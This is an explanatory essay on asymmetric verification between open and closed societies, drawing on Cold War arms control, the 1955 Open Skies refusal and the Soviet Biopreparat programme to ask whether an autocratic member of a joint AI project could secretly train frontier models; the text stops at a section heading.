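# Closed Societies and Asymmetric Verification: Could Autocratic Members of a Joint AI Project Cheat in Secret?

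## Why is it harder to check a closed society than an open one?

Asymmetric verification occurs when an agreement binds two parties to the same rules, but one's compliance is much easier to check than the other's. It arises mostly between an open society and a closed one, whose government controls the press, courts, travel, scientific exchange and independent associations, so little information gets out against its will. American officials and writers complained about it through much of the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating limits on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The same problem would arise if several governments agreed to build the most advanced AI together and one of them was an autocracy that could run a second, secret project at home.

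### Verification and its tools

Verification means judging from evidence whether a party keeps an agreement, and monitoring means gathering that evidence. The difference matters because a photograph or an intercepted signal is rarely conclusive by itself. Derek Leebaert gave an example in *The Verification Issue* (1987), a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation. American intelligence agencies had watched a laser facility go up in Soviet Central Asia and still disagreed about what it was for.

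States do much of their monitoring through national technical means, which are a state's own satellites, sensors and signals interception, used to watch another state without entering it. Negotiators deliberately left the term vague. According to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, American participants usually explained that the Soviet side would not recognise US listening posts in third countries, while the US side would accept no definition that excluded them. These methods work best on large objects in the open. Leebaert noted that the SALT agreements of the 1970s limited missile launchers and not warheads because satellites could in theory count launchers, whereas counting warheads required inspectors, whom the Soviet government refused to admit. Even launchers were sometimes hard to find, and in 1986 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff listed 36 mobile launchers for the SS-20,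 a Soviet intermediate-range missile, as "unlocated".

On-site inspections, in which foreign or international inspectors visit facilities on a state's territory, can answer questions that satellites cannot. Inspectors' access varies widely between treaties. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes how the START I treaty on strategic nuclear weapons let each side keep inspectors at certain plants around the clock to check every vehicle large enough to carry an item limited by the treaty. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member can request a challenge inspection of another member, who gets 12 hours' notice and cannot refuse. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons, has no formal inspection process. *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues) scored 31 agreements from 0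 to 100 on the strength of their written verification rules. START I scored 58.69 and the BWC 18.82. These scores don't measure how many cheats the rules caught.

A government that is not cheating can still have reason to resist inspection, because a visit thorough enough to prove compliance may also expose military weaknesses or secrets. This problem is known as the transparency-security trade-off. *The politics of verification*, a 1985 SIPRI chapter, points out that one agency can use monitoring data to confirm compliance while another uses the same data to aim missiles. Soviet officials therefore treated much inspection as espionage, including President Eisenhower's 1955 Open Skies proposal for mutual reconnaissance flights. Americans had reservations too. When asked about Soviet inspectors in US defence plants, the former CIA director William Colby doubted that the aircraft maker Lockheed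 would like Soviet colonels walking through its secret workshops.

All of this concerns places the inspectors know about. In a typical inspection agreement, each state lists its relevant facilities, and inspectors check the declared sites against that list. Finding an undeclared site, one the state has left off the list, often means searching a whole country. Leebaert thought such a search nearly hopeless for intermediate-range missiles because the Soviet Union was vast, the missiles were small, and the factories could pass for ordinary industrial plants. Careful procedures at a known missile plant would help little if a second plant was running elsewhere.

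Leebaert used an example to show the effect of a false starting figure. Suppose the United States believes the Soviet Union has 440 SS-20 launchers, the Soviet side agrees, and the true number is 800. If the two then agree to a 50 per cent cut, Washington expects 220 launchers to remain. Leebaert put the real remainder at 400, half of the true total. But if the Soviet side destroyed only the 220 launchers that the agreed figure requires, 580 would remain, and inspectors watching the destruction would see nothing wrong.

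Dual-use sites, which serve both civilian and military purposes, are even harder to check, because an inspector who has found the building may still not know what goes on inside. The inspector then needs someone to say where to look and what to ask.

### How a violation comes out

Societal verification is the detection of violations by citizens, employees, scientists and journalists instead of official inspectors. Many people in an open society can do this. It works through several channels, and a closed state can obstruct each of them.

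- The press. Reporters investigate, trade journals describe new hardware and officials leak. In a closed state editors print what the government permits.
- The legislature. Opposition members can question officials in public and demand documents. A closed state has no opposition with the power to call a hearing.
- Budgets. The US president and defence secretary publish long accounts of military spending, so a secret programme needs a false heading that will survive hostile readers. A closed government can publish one total, or a false one.
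- Courts. A lawsuit can force an agency or a company to produce its records. Where judges answer to the leadership that runs the secret programme, no such suit gets far. (Courts can hinder verification too: Leebaert mentioned worries that inspecting private American firms would violate their constitutional protection against searches.)
- Planning records. A large building needs land, permits, water and power, and in many democracies the neighbours can read the application and object. A closed state can exempt the site, register it under another name or bar the public from the district.
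- Trade unions. Independent unions make noise about dangerous work. A union under state control passes the complaint upward and keeps it there.
- Scientific publication. Researchers publish, name their funders and meet colleagues abroad, who notice when a group goes quiet. A closed government vets the papers and withholds the travel permits.
- Employees. Someone who objects to secret work can go to a reporter, a legislator or a lawyer. In a closed state that person risks prison and has almost nobody at home to tell.

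If cheating in a closed society is exposed, the disclosure tends to come from abroad. Wasil and colleagues give two examples. An exile opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, and defectors exposed the biological weapons programme that the Soviet Union hid behind a civilian organisation, Biopreparat.

The channels also depend on one another. A leak has little effect unless a newspaper prints it, and the story is soon forgotten unless a committee or a court takes it up. In an open country, a disclosure can get around one blocked channel, but a government that controls all of them can stop it at any stage. Such a government may even withhold information from its own officials. SIPRI reports that in the early SALT talks, Soviet diplomats knew strikingly little about the weapons under discussion, and their military colleagues were reluctant to tell them.

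Information from an open society can still be unreliable. SIPRI called the American output a "glut" and warned that much of it was inaccurate, speculative or politically inspired. Even so, Soviet analysts learned far more from it than American analysts could from Soviet publications.

### The asymmetry claim

Leebaert summarized the argument on 28 August 1987, five weeks after the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev accepted a global ban on intermediate and shorter-range nuclear missiles. He wrote that Moscow could discover the key facts about American compliance just by following the US media, public debate and congressional hearings. Washington could have no such confidence about Soviet compliance, given Soviet treaty violations and what he called Moscow's "obsessive secrecy". He also argued that the adversarial American political system "forces Washington to comply", so openness would prevent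 violations as well as reveal them.

He was writing during a political fight, and he wanted Congress to press on with missile defence as insurance against cheating. Others on his side were blunter. Epstein argued in *Disinformation*, a *Commentary* article, that the CIA could not verify an arms-control agreement at all. During the Senate debate on the missile treaty, Reason's *Trust But Verify* called it common knowledge that the Soviets were "not to be trusted".

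Some supporters of arms control held this view too. In 1976 the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which was responsible for negotiating such treaties, conceded that the BWC's bans were "difficult to verify, particularly in countries with relatively closed societies". It judged the treaty worth having anyway because it thought biological weapons were of doubtful use and would not shift the balance between nuclear powers.

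SIPRI accepted that information flowed much more freely out of the United States than out of the Soviet Union, but thought the importance of this difference was exaggerated. American agencies did not seem to lack information about Soviet military activities, and Colby said they had penetrated the secrecy around Soviet weapons and forces over thirty years of work. This argument is fair for missiles and bombers but much weaker for laboratories, as defectors from the Soviet biological programme later showed.

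Leebaert overstated his case as well. He wrote that the Soviets never released data on their weapons, but late in the SALT II talks the Soviet delegation had handed over official figures for heavy bombers and launchers. Its chief said this had "just repealed four hundred years of Russian history". Leebaert also doubted that the coming missile treaty could be verified with confidence, but Wan and colleagues give it the third-highest score of their 31 agreements.

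### Cheating, hiding and being believed

Arguments of this kind usually conflate three claims: that closed states cheat more, that they hide cheating better, and that other states believe them less even when they comply. Each could be true without the others. Leebaert relied on all three, citing Soviet violations as evidence of cheating, Soviet secrecy as evidence of hiding, and opinion polls as evidence of distrust.

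Closed states may plausibly also cheat more, because a ruler who faces no opposition, court or free press faces fewer consequences at home for breaking a promise. This is hard to test because historians can count only the violations that came out. If closed states are better at hiding violations, the count will understate theirs, and an open state's record may look worse simply because more of it is visible. People also disagree about what to count. When the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of breaking several agreements, a senior Pentagon official, Richard Perle, testified that some allies did not take the violations as seriously as Washington did.

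How easily a state can hide something depends at least as much on the kind of object as on the kind of government. The Soviet Union built a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, which the United States regarded as a breach of the 1972 treaty on missile defences. American intelligence missed it for about 18 months, by Leebaert's account because nobody knew to look there. The delay could count as a success for secrecy, but outsiders still found this big, fixed structure in a remote region of a closed state. A weapons laboratory inside a pharmaceutical plant would be much harder to detect by satellite.

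Whether a state is believed depends partly on who is judging it. In one poll that Leebaert cited, 65 per cent of Americans did not trust the Soviet Union to keep its word; in another, 81 per cent thought it had not lived up to SALT II. A closed government that keeps its promise has trouble proving it, because nobody independent of the government can confirm it. But part of the difficulty comes from the open society's own politics. In the Soviet Union, a small and politically similar group at the top needed reassurance, whereas in the United States a treaty needed the votes of two-thirds of the Senate, and every sceptical senator and interest group had access to the mass media. SIPRI considered this difference in domestic politics more important than the difference in available information. It also suspected that some complaints about verification were a cover for opposition to the agreements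 themselves. The Reagan administration called a ban on anti-satellite weapons unverifiable, while many of its officials, according to one analysis that SIPRI quotes, opposed the idea of such a pact.

Better satellites and wider inspection rights make cheating harder to hide. They do less to reduce the temptation to cheat, which depends on what a violator stands to gain and what happens if it is caught, and they may not reduce distrust either. If fear of Soviet concealment had been the only obstacle to agreement, better monitoring would have removed that obstacle.

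### What a joint AI project would ask of its members

A joint project here means one in which several governments together fund and oversee the building of frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a tentative sketch by the philosopher William MacAskill, proposes one with nine founding states. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the votes, and other countries, including China, could join later. Members would agree to ban all frontier training runs outside the project. The ban would give the project at least a temporary monopoly, which MacAskill wants so that its managers can slow down or pause for a few months at a dangerous moment, hold back harmful uses, and more easily protect the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI model; anyone who copies them has the model). Without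 the ban, a member that kept training its own system during a pause would take the lead, perhaps using knowledge its scientists had brought home from the shared laboratory.

A covert parallel effort is secret AI development by a member that has made this promise. It would need compute, which means the chips used to train and run AI systems and the calculations those chips perform. Analysts often measure a stock of chips in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would give the same performance. MacAskill's plan puts kill switches in the project's data centres and divides the encrypted weights among the founders, mainly to protect against the United States seizing the project for itself. Neither measure would work on a data centre that a member has never declared. AI chips are also dual use, so a member could own many of them for lawful commercial work.

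No such project existed as of early December 2026, though governments had issued looser statements. In October, the United States and 16 other countries endorsed an initiative on AI for scientific discovery and researchers' access to computing, according to IANS's *US, 16 nations back 'super intelligence' push* (2026). In November, governments and seven companies signed on to a text backing independent safety assessments and better incident reporting, but the French presidency gave no timetable or sanctions for it, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

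The nearest thing to a joint project is the European Future AI Initiative, which Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026) announced on 2 December. Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland are setting it up with the European Commission. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* describes it as a joint laboratory for frontier models. It should begin work in the second quarter of 2027. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* puts the resources for its first phase at more than €1 billion, some of it in kind. It says the seven states are considering contributing 100 million hours of graphics-processor time a year, equivalent to roughly 11,400 processors running continuously. All seven are democracies, and Libnanews describes no obligation for them to give up frontier work elsewhere.

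## Why did the Soviet Union reject Open Skies in 1955?

People who distrust closed states often take a refusal of inspection as an admission of guilt. The best-known refusal of the Cold War came in July 1955, when President Eisenhower proposed Open Skies at a Geneva meeting of the leaders of the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France, and the Soviet leaders turned it down. American officials recorded much of what each side said, so we can compare the reasons Soviet leaders gave with what they stood to lose under the plan.

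### The offer and where it came from

In *Statement on Disarmament Presented at the Geneva Conference*, Eisenhower (1955) proposed to the Soviet delegates on 21 July that their two countries immediately take two steps. Each would give the other a complete blueprint of its military establishments, "from one end of our countries to the other". Each would also let the other fly over its territory and take home as many photographs as it liked to study. The blueprints would have served as declarations, and each side could have used the flights to look for anything the other had left out.

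The plan did not limit any weapons. Eisenhower told the conference that his government knew of no inspection method that would ensure nuclear weapons had been eliminated, and no accounting method that would establish what a country really spent on arms. He had the more modest aim of reducing the fear of surprise attack. A government preparing such an attack has to move bombers and troops into position, and it would hesitate if it knew the other side was photographing its airfields. A week later, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 256th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955), Eisenhower and his disarmament adviser Harold Stassen made clear that the blueprints would not include nuclear weapon designs.

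Historians usually trace Open Skies to a panel of academics and officials chaired by the economic historian Walt Rostow. Nelson Rockefeller, a special assistant to the president, gathered the panel at the Marine base at Quantico, Virginia, in June 1955. A secret letter from Rostow to Rockefeller that month, included in the State Department's *Discussions at Washington, New York, and San Francisco on Procedures*, gives the group's name as the Quantico Vulnerabilities Panel, referring to Soviet vulnerabilities. In a staff memo of 23 June, *Report of the Quantico Vulnerabilities Panel*, Corso (1955) wrote that "unrealistic proposals" cancelled out most of the panel's good points.

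Eisenhower's advisers, including Rockefeller, Stassen, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and NATO's supreme commander, discussed the plan at length in his Geneva villa on the evening before he presented it. Livingston Merchant, a senior diplomat who was there, recalled in the State Department's *July 20, 1955* that nobody argued against it and that they mostly debated whether to put it inside a general statement on disarmament or let it stand alone.

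### What the Soviet leaders answered

When Eisenhower made the proposal, Nikolai Bulganin, the Soviet premier, who was chairing the session, said that his government would study it. At the buffet afterwards, Nikita Khrushchev, the head of the Communist Party, gave an answer that Charles Bohlen, the American ambassador to Moscow, called "100 percent negative" in his *Memorandum of the Conversation at the Buffet, Palais des Nations, Geneva* (1955). Khrushchev argued that the flights would do nothing for disarmament and would merely let both intelligence services confirm the fragmentary information they already had. He said that the way to reduce tension was to reduce armaments, which the plan left as they were or even allowed to grow. Marshal Zhukov, the defence minister, said that as a military man he agreed.

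Eisenhower then told Zhukov that he would surely have given a great many rubles during the war for good aerial photographs of the enemy's positions. Zhukov and Khrushchev replied that this was true in wartime. Eisenhower answered that in peacetime the same knowledge would reassure each side against surprise attack. Both sides were describing the same photographs, which can reassure or endanger a country depending on what the other government means to do with them.

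American accounts of Khrushchev's reaction do not quite match. In Bohlen's record, Khrushchev was convinced that Eisenhower was sincere. But Eisenhower told the National Security Council on 28 July that Khrushchev had called the plan impractical and primarily a propaganda move. According to the minutes of that meeting, Khrushchev asked him to accept a Soviet inspection plan of 10 May instead. Eisenhower said he would accept it if the Soviets accepted his, and Khrushchev did not reply. Khrushchev may have conceded Eisenhower's sincerity out of politeness, or Eisenhower may have remembered the conversation as sharper than it was. Eisenhower thought the Soviet delegation was divided and that some members had taken his offer seriously.

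Bulganin sent the considered answer in a letter of 19 September. He had two main objections. The plan covered only the territory of the two countries, so it left out their allies and the many American bases abroad from which bombers could reach the Soviet Union. It also did nothing by itself to cut armaments. Bulganin did not formally reject the plan, but the New Zealand newspaper The Press, in *Message by Bulganin* (1956), reported that he "threw cold water" on the idea. Eisenhower had a heart attack five days after the letter, and in his *Letter to Nikolai Bulganin, Chairman, Council of Ministers, U.S.S.R.* (1955) he replied only briefly that Bulganin's letter raised "a good many questions".

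The Soviet Union fairly objected that the first proposal left out US overseas bases. On 7 October the United States offered to extend aerial inspection to other countries, which would have covered those bases, but Moscow did not accept that either.

### Why they refused

Khrushchev's stated reason had a long history. In June 1946 the American delegate Bernard Baruch proposed an international authority to control atomic energy, with the United States giving up its weapons only in stages as the controls began to work. Five days later Andrei Gromyko proposed, for the Soviet Union, that a ban come first and methods of enforcing it afterwards. A Soviet ambassador later compared the American approach to quarrelling over which mothballs to buy for a bearskin while the bear was still in the woods. According to SIPRI, Americans thought that promises to disarm without controls were empty, while Soviet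 officials thought that controls without disarmament were espionage.

Soviet officials could reject Open Skies on principle because it offered control without any disarmament. But they had already compromised on that principle. On 10 May 1955, their delegation at the UN disarmament talks had offered to let an international body set up control posts at large ports, railway junctions, main roads and aerodromes during the first stage of disarmament. James Wadsworth, the American delegate, welcomed this as a reversal of the Soviet position, though he thought the inspection still fell short of the minimum for safety. The Soviet government would not have made this offer if it had been unwilling to accept any foreign observers. The posts would have given warning of an army on the move, but observers at fixed points could not have photographed the whole country.

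In the 1985 SIPRI chapter, Allan Krass attributed the refusal to the photographs themselves. By 1955, he argued, the United States had the weapons for a counterforce attack, meaning a nuclear strike on the other side's nuclear forces, but lacked good information about where those forces were. Target intelligence was so poor through the 1950s that it encouraged "creative guesswork", a phrase he quotes from an earlier historian. Blueprints and unlimited photography would have filled the gap. Documents show that top American officials really feared a surprise attack, so Krass did not conclude that Eisenhower was bluffing about the danger. He argued that the same flights could calm that fear and also make an American first strike more likely to succeed.

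Others think Khrushchev was hiding weakness. SIPRI describes a clear imbalance of forces in America's favour, and in 1956 photographs from American spy planes helped show that Washington had overestimated the Soviet long-range bomber fleet. A government that benefits when its rival overestimates its strength has good reason to refuse aerial photography. No Soviet leader mentions this motive in the American records of the Geneva talks, but that proves little, because no leader would admit it to a rival. The motive is also hard to separate from Krass's, because a photograph that shows how few bombers a country has also shows where they are parked, and a small force on a few known airfields is much easier to destroy than a large one.

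A more cynical reading is that Washington expected a refusal and wanted credit for asking. SIPRI says many people believed this, and Khrushchev evidently did too. The day after the proposal, he remarked in Eisenhower's hearing that there were always people at conferences who made offers they knew the other side would turn down. When Eisenhower told him to take up the offer, Khrushchev said he had not meant the president.

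The State Department's secret minutes contain evidence both that the offer was sincere and that it was propaganda. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles told the National Security Council not to follow up the plan as if it were a "propaganda stunt", and he suggested sending Moscow a note with further details, which Stassen's staff was already drafting. Senator William Knowland had imagined hundreds of Soviet aircraft dropping nuclear bombs during their "peaceful" reconnaissance, and Dulles replied that the number of planes might be quite small. Officials don't usually work out such details for an offer they consider propaganda. Yet Dulles also said that for at least a month they should not "belabor" the Soviets for refusing, and he was pleased that Geneva had put the Soviet Union on the defensive.

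*Open Skies*, a study of the proposal and its later revival, combines these motives. It says the Americans meant to test whether Moscow was serious about disarmament and, if the plan succeeded, to lift the secrecy around Soviet military activity. The United States stood to gain either way. Acceptance would have given it the photographs, and refusal gave it an argument, which Eisenhower used in a later letter to Bulganin, complaining that Moscow had rejected even this first step. Opinion abroad was divided. TIME's *Ike's Proposal* quoted a Japanese daily that called the offer perhaps the greatest recent statement toward a world without war, and an Indian one that saw no practical value in it without agreement on disarmament, which was also Khrushchev's complaint.

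But American hopes for propaganda can explain only why Washington made the offer, not why Moscow refused it, especially if accepting would have exposed the offer as a bluff. Krass's explanation has the best support because it fits what Khrushchev and Zhukov said in private, the documented American shortage of targets, and the kinds of inspection that Moscow was willing to discuss.

A later Soviet offer also fits this explanation. In November 1956, according to the New Zealand Press Association's *Russia Calls for New Arms Talks*, Moscow proposed aerial photography up to 500 miles on either side of the border between East and West in Europe. Measured from the line between the two German states, that zone would have stretched east to near the Soviet frontier with Poland and west past Paris to about London. It would have covered the armies facing each other but excluded almost all Soviet territory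 and all of the United States. Still, all of this is inferred from Soviet behaviour and American notes. A record of what Soviet leaders said among themselves in the summer of 1955 would be better evidence.

The Soviet Union could not have rejected Open Skies to hide a violation of an arms agreement, because in 1955 it had no agreement with the United States that limited bombers, missiles or nuclear weapons. A closed state can therefore refuse inspection even when it has no violation to hide, which affects how much later refusals reveal about cheating. If a closed state that kept its promises would reject a plan like Open Skies nine times out of ten, and a cheating one would reject it every time, a refusal would raise the odds of cheating by only about a tenth. It would be stronger evidence if honest governments usually accepted the same inspection. The 1955 refusal does not show whether Soviet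 leaders would have kept a disarmament treaty if they had signed one.

### The transparency-security trade-off

Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, turned the problem Krass described into a general theory. They ask why rivals rarely agree to limit weapons, even though building them often leaves both sides roughly where they started, only poorer, and a deal could preserve the same balance at lower cost. They argue that the main obstacle is the transparency-security trade-off. If a deal exposes too much, the inspecting side may break it to exploit what it has learned.

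The trade-off can be written as an inequality. Let *t* be the amount that inspectors see. There is some smallest amount, *t*<sub>min</sub>, that would detect cheating reliably enough, and some largest amount, *t*<sub>max</sub>, that the inspected state can safely reveal. A deal is possible only if

*t*<sub>min</sub> ≤ *t*<sub>max</sub>.

If even the smallest useful inspection would reveal more than the state can safely disclose, any inspection regime will either tell the inspectors too little or reveal too much about the state, however the agreement is worded.

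A toy calculation, much simpler than Coe and Vaynman's own model, shows where the two limits come from. Say a cheater gains *G* if nobody notices and loses *L* if inspectors catch it, and inspectors who see the amount *t* catch it with probability *p*(*t*). Cheating does not pay if the expected loss is at least as large as the expected gain:

*p*(*t*) × *L* ≥ (1 − *p*(*t*)) × *G*, which means *p*(*t*) ≥ *G* / (*G* + *L*).

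If a secret force is worth three times as much as the penalty for being caught, inspectors must have at least a 75 per cent chance of finding it. The smallest *t* that gives them this chance is *t*<sub>min</sub>. Let *B* be what the inspected state gains from the deal, such as money saved and a lower risk of war, and let *S*(*t*) be the harm to the state from what inspectors learn. The state can accept any *t* for which *S*(*t*) is no larger than *B*, and the largest such *t* is *t*<sub>max</sub>.

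Khrushchev's complaint that the plan left armaments alone makes sense in these terms. Open Skies would not have saved either side money on weapons, so *B* consisted only of reassurance against an American surprise attack, and the plan would also have lengthened American target lists. The Soviets preferred to settle disarmament first partly because they wanted a larger *B* before accepting *S*. The demand could also have been a stalling tactic, and Americans often took it for one.

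Mutual inspection can reveal more new information about a closed country than about an open one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each country has 100 important military sites, and that the Soviet Union already knows of 90 American sites while the United States knows of 30 Soviet ones. If both open their skies completely, the United States learns of 70 more sites and the Soviet Union learns of 10. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (Vaynman 2021) lists the existing openness of a country's security establishment as one factor in how severe the trade-off will be. An open state has already revealed most of its information through newspapers and published budgets, so it gives up little by offering "equal" inspection. Such an offer is therefore weak evidence of good faith.

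In their online appendix, Coe and Vaynman extend their model to the case in which both sides may arm, and report that the main results still hold. So the difficulty remains even when each side inspects the other. Each side now has its own *t*<sub>min</sub> and *t*<sub>max</sub>, and all four limits must be met.

In the talks on banning nuclear tests in the late 1950s and early 1960s, the two sides came close to putting numbers on the inequality. Seismometers could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. They first asked to visit the site of any unidentified tremor, then asked for 20 visits a year, and under President Kennedy lowered that to seven, with an undisclosed fallback of six. The Soviets went from allowing none to allowing three and would go no higher, so there was no number both sides would accept.

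SIPRI warns that the two sides were much further apart than the figures of seven and three visits suggest, because they also disagreed about how the visits should work. American negotiators called the number of visits a technical question, while Soviet negotiators called it a political one. A growing group of American experts thought three visits would have been enough to deter cheating. If they were right, *t*<sub>min</sub> was lower than Washington said.

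What inspectors verify matters as much as how often they come. In 1961 the two governments signed a joint statement of principles for disarmament, but immediately disagreed over whether inspectors could check the weapons each side kept as well as those it destroyed. The American negotiator, John McCloy, insisted that they must. His Soviet counterpart, Valerian Zorin, said his government favoured strict control over disarmament but opposed any control over armaments. An inspector can watch a bomber being cut up without learning where the others are based. But to confirm that a country has kept no more than the agreed number, inspectors have to search for others, and that search produces the list of targets that Soviet officials feared.

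Some of this exposure can be avoided. Vaynman distinguishes between information that inspectors need and information they pick up incidentally. An inspector who comes to look at one battleship may notice other things at the naval base, or collect revealing dust on his shoes. Both superpowers routinely put intelligence officers on their inspection teams and quietly accepted that the other did too. Engineers can limit such leakage with instruments that measure only what the treaty requires, provided that the inspected side can confirm how the instruments work. Designs already exist for checking a nuclear warhead without revealing how it is built, and inspectors of AI data centres would need something similar for model weights. But instruments can't help when the treaty requires a side to reveal the dangerous information itself, such as the locations of its bases, which the other side could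 use as a target list.

### Looking without permission

The United States soon began flying over the Soviet Union without its consent. The new American spy plane, the U-2, made its first test flights in August 1955, weeks after Geneva, and first flew over the Soviet Union in July 1956. Soviet radar could track it, but Soviet fighters could not climb high enough to reach it. Moscow protested until 1 May 1960, when a Soviet missile brought down a U-2 and its pilot, Francis Gary Powers. Eisenhower then stopped the flights over Soviet territory. By August of that year, an American satellite had returned its first film of the Soviet Union.

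Officials were considering satellites before Geneva. The National Security Council's *U.S. Scientific Satellite Program*, a policy paper of May 1955, included an annex with the views of Rockefeller, who would soon sponsor the Quantico panel. Satellites had a great political advantage over aircraft because they did not cross national airspace. The Soviet Union could hardly object to satellites passing over its territory after it launched Sputnik over other countries in 1957, and it later accepted satellite reconnaissance as legitimate.

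Vaynman argues that agreements which rely on such unilateral monitoring avoid the transparency-security trade-off, because they expose nothing that the other side could not already see. That is true of the agreements, but the monitoring itself had already exposed the Soviet Union. American satellites collected much of the target information that Khrushchev had refused to hand over, and by the early 1970s his successors could no longer protect it by refusing a treaty. They could still bargain over what satellites could see, such as the launchers covered by the SALT agreements. By then the Soviet Union also had its own satellites and a nuclear force close to America's in size, so being seen was less dangerous. The refusal in 1955 gave the Soviet Union a few years of secrecy while its arsenal was most vulnerable.

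In the 1980s, a Soviet military journal still called Western proposals for greater openness "legitimized espionage" that would help NATO aim its new missiles, according to SIPRI. Then Soviet politics changed, Moscow began to admit inspectors to its missile sites, and in 1989 President George H. W. Bush revived Eisenhower's idea. Members of NATO and the former Warsaw Pact signed the Treaty on Open Skies in March 1992, after the Soviet Union had dissolved. This timing fits Vaynman's argument in *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), as summarized by New Books Network, that uncertainty from changes of leadership or social unrest can make arms control possible between adversaries.

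The Open Skies treaty took effect in 2002 and let members fly unarmed aircraft over one another's entire territory at short notice. It had more safeguards than the 1955 plan. Negotiators limited the cameras' resolution, let the host country inspect the aircraft and put its own people on board, and gave every member the right to copies of the pictures. Vaynman notes that the treaty went further than most in specifying the technology that members could use. The photographs were more useful to smaller members without satellites than to the United States and Russia, whose satellites already showed most of the same things.

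The United States and Russia both belonged to the treaty for less than two decades. American officials accused Russia of restricting flights over Kaliningrad and near the Georgian border, and Secretary of State Mike Pompeo said Moscow appeared to be using its Open Skies pictures to help target critical infrastructure in the United States and Europe. The United States left in November 2020. Russia left in December 2021, saying it had no guarantee that America's allies would not pass their photographs to Washington. Each government now worried about what the other might learn from a flight, much as Khrushchev and Zhukov had at the buffet.

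## How did the Soviet Union hide a biological weapons programme behind Biopreparat?

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) in April 1972 but went on developing biological weapons until it dissolved in 1991. Unlike its refusal of Open Skies in 1955, this broke an arms agreement. Much of the work went on inside Biopreparat, a civilian organisation that also worked on vaccines and medicines. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), by Leitenberg and Zilinskas, is the fullest book on the subject, and it concludes that the programme cost billions of rubles and added nothing to the country's security. The Federation of American Scientists' review of the book, *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, calls the Soviet effort by far the largest and most sophisticated of its kind.

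### A ban without inspectors

The BWC bans making, acquiring, keeping or passing on biological weapons, but it does not list forbidden microbes. Members may hold microbes for protective or other peaceful purposes, so the same culture can be lawful in a vaccine institute and unlawful in a weapons laboratory.

The treaty grew out of a British proposal to ban biological weapons separately from chemical ones. Britain had already given up its own offensive programme when President Nixon ended the American one in November 1969. The Soviet government at first objected to the proposal but changed its mind in 1971. According to Leitenberg's (2014) statement to a committee of the US Congress, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, American and Soviet negotiators then settled the final wording and dropped the British draft's ban on research and its provision for on-site verification.

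Each omission made the other more serious. Because the treaty allowed research, a country could lawfully stock laboratories with dangerous microbes, and an accuser had to show that the work there had moved from research into development. The treaty provided no inspectors, so the accuser could not send anyone into the laboratories to check.

At the end of 1971, a few months before the signing, the Central Committee of the Communist Party under Leonid Brezhnev approved what Leitenberg calls a massive expansion of the Soviet programme. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, places the decision between 1969 and 1971, and says that a top-secret edict of 1971 ordered the creation of Biopreparat. The Federation of American Scientists' profile of the organisation, *Biopreparat*, gives its starting date as 1973. All of these dates could be right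 if the leaders decided first and then took a year or two to set the organisation up.

Moscow therefore came to support the treaty at about the time its leaders decided to expand the biological weapons programme that the treaty would ban. The papers from those years remain classified, so historians cannot say whether anyone told the Soviet diplomats about that decision. Leitenberg dates the violation from March 1975, when the treaty took effect, while Zilinskas thinks the Soviet Union was already violating the treaty's main provisions on the day it signed.

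### Who ran the programme, and how large it was

Soviet officials had involved civilian health institutions in weapons work long before Biopreparat. A secret decree started the biological weapons programme in 1928, and under it the civilian health commissariat, which had at least 35 research institutions, had to carry out military requests. Zilinskas (2006), in *The Anti-Plague System and the Soviet Biological Warfare Program*, knows of no other country that involved its national health agency in offensive work.

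In the early 1970s the General Staff put the expanded programme under a new body, the 15th Directorate of the Ministry of Defence, which used the code name Post Office Box A-1968. General Yefim Smirnov, an army doctor and former health minister, led the directorate until 1985. Biopreparat and the civilian ministries officially ran their institutes, but those institutes followed the directorate's orders on weapons work.

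| Body | Ostensible purpose | Part in the weapons programme | Main sites known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry of Defence | Military hygiene and medicine | Overall direction, and its own research, testing and production | Kirov, Sverdlovsk, Zagorsk, Vozrozhdeniye Island |
| Biopreparat | Vaccines and pharmaceuticals | Ferment, the programme for weapons against people | Koltsovo, Leningrad, Lyubuchany, Obolensk, Stepnogorsk |
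| Ministry of Agriculture | Farming | Ekology, the programme for weapons against animals and crops | Little known |
| Ministry of Health | Public health | Samples and research results from its anti-plague institutes | Saratov, Rostov, Volgograd |

The Academy of Sciences also helped. A later director of one of its institutes named five Academy institutes among the main participants, though he called the work "biosecurity".

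Estimates of the programme's size depend on which sites are counted. Leitenberg gives 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities for all four bodies together, plus the test site on Vozrozhdeniye Island in the Aral Sea. The Federation of American Scientists gives about 40 for Biopreparat alone, a dozen of them major complexes. The Federation's figure probably includes Biopreparat plants that made ordinary medicines, because if both figures covered the same kind of site, the three ministries would have had ten at most between them. Zilinskas's list of the major offensive sites in the 1980s is much shorter, with four under the Ministry of Defence and five under Biopreparat.

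The programme's staff are even harder to count. The Federation of American Scientists says that Biopreparat's staff were split about evenly between developing weapons and working on cures. But most of those who worked on Ferment did not know what it was for, so even an honest census would not have reliably counted the weapons workers. All these figures are also weighted towards the civilian side of the programme, because the witnesses come from it. Zilinskas calls the Ministry of Defence's own part larger and more important, and outsiders know very little about it.

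Some plants did not need to produce weapons in peacetime. Leitenberg describes seven or eight "mobilization capacity" facilities, which could have started large-scale production within a year if the leadership expected a major war. Until then, a visitor might have found little evidence of a weapons programme.

### Cover stories inside cover stories

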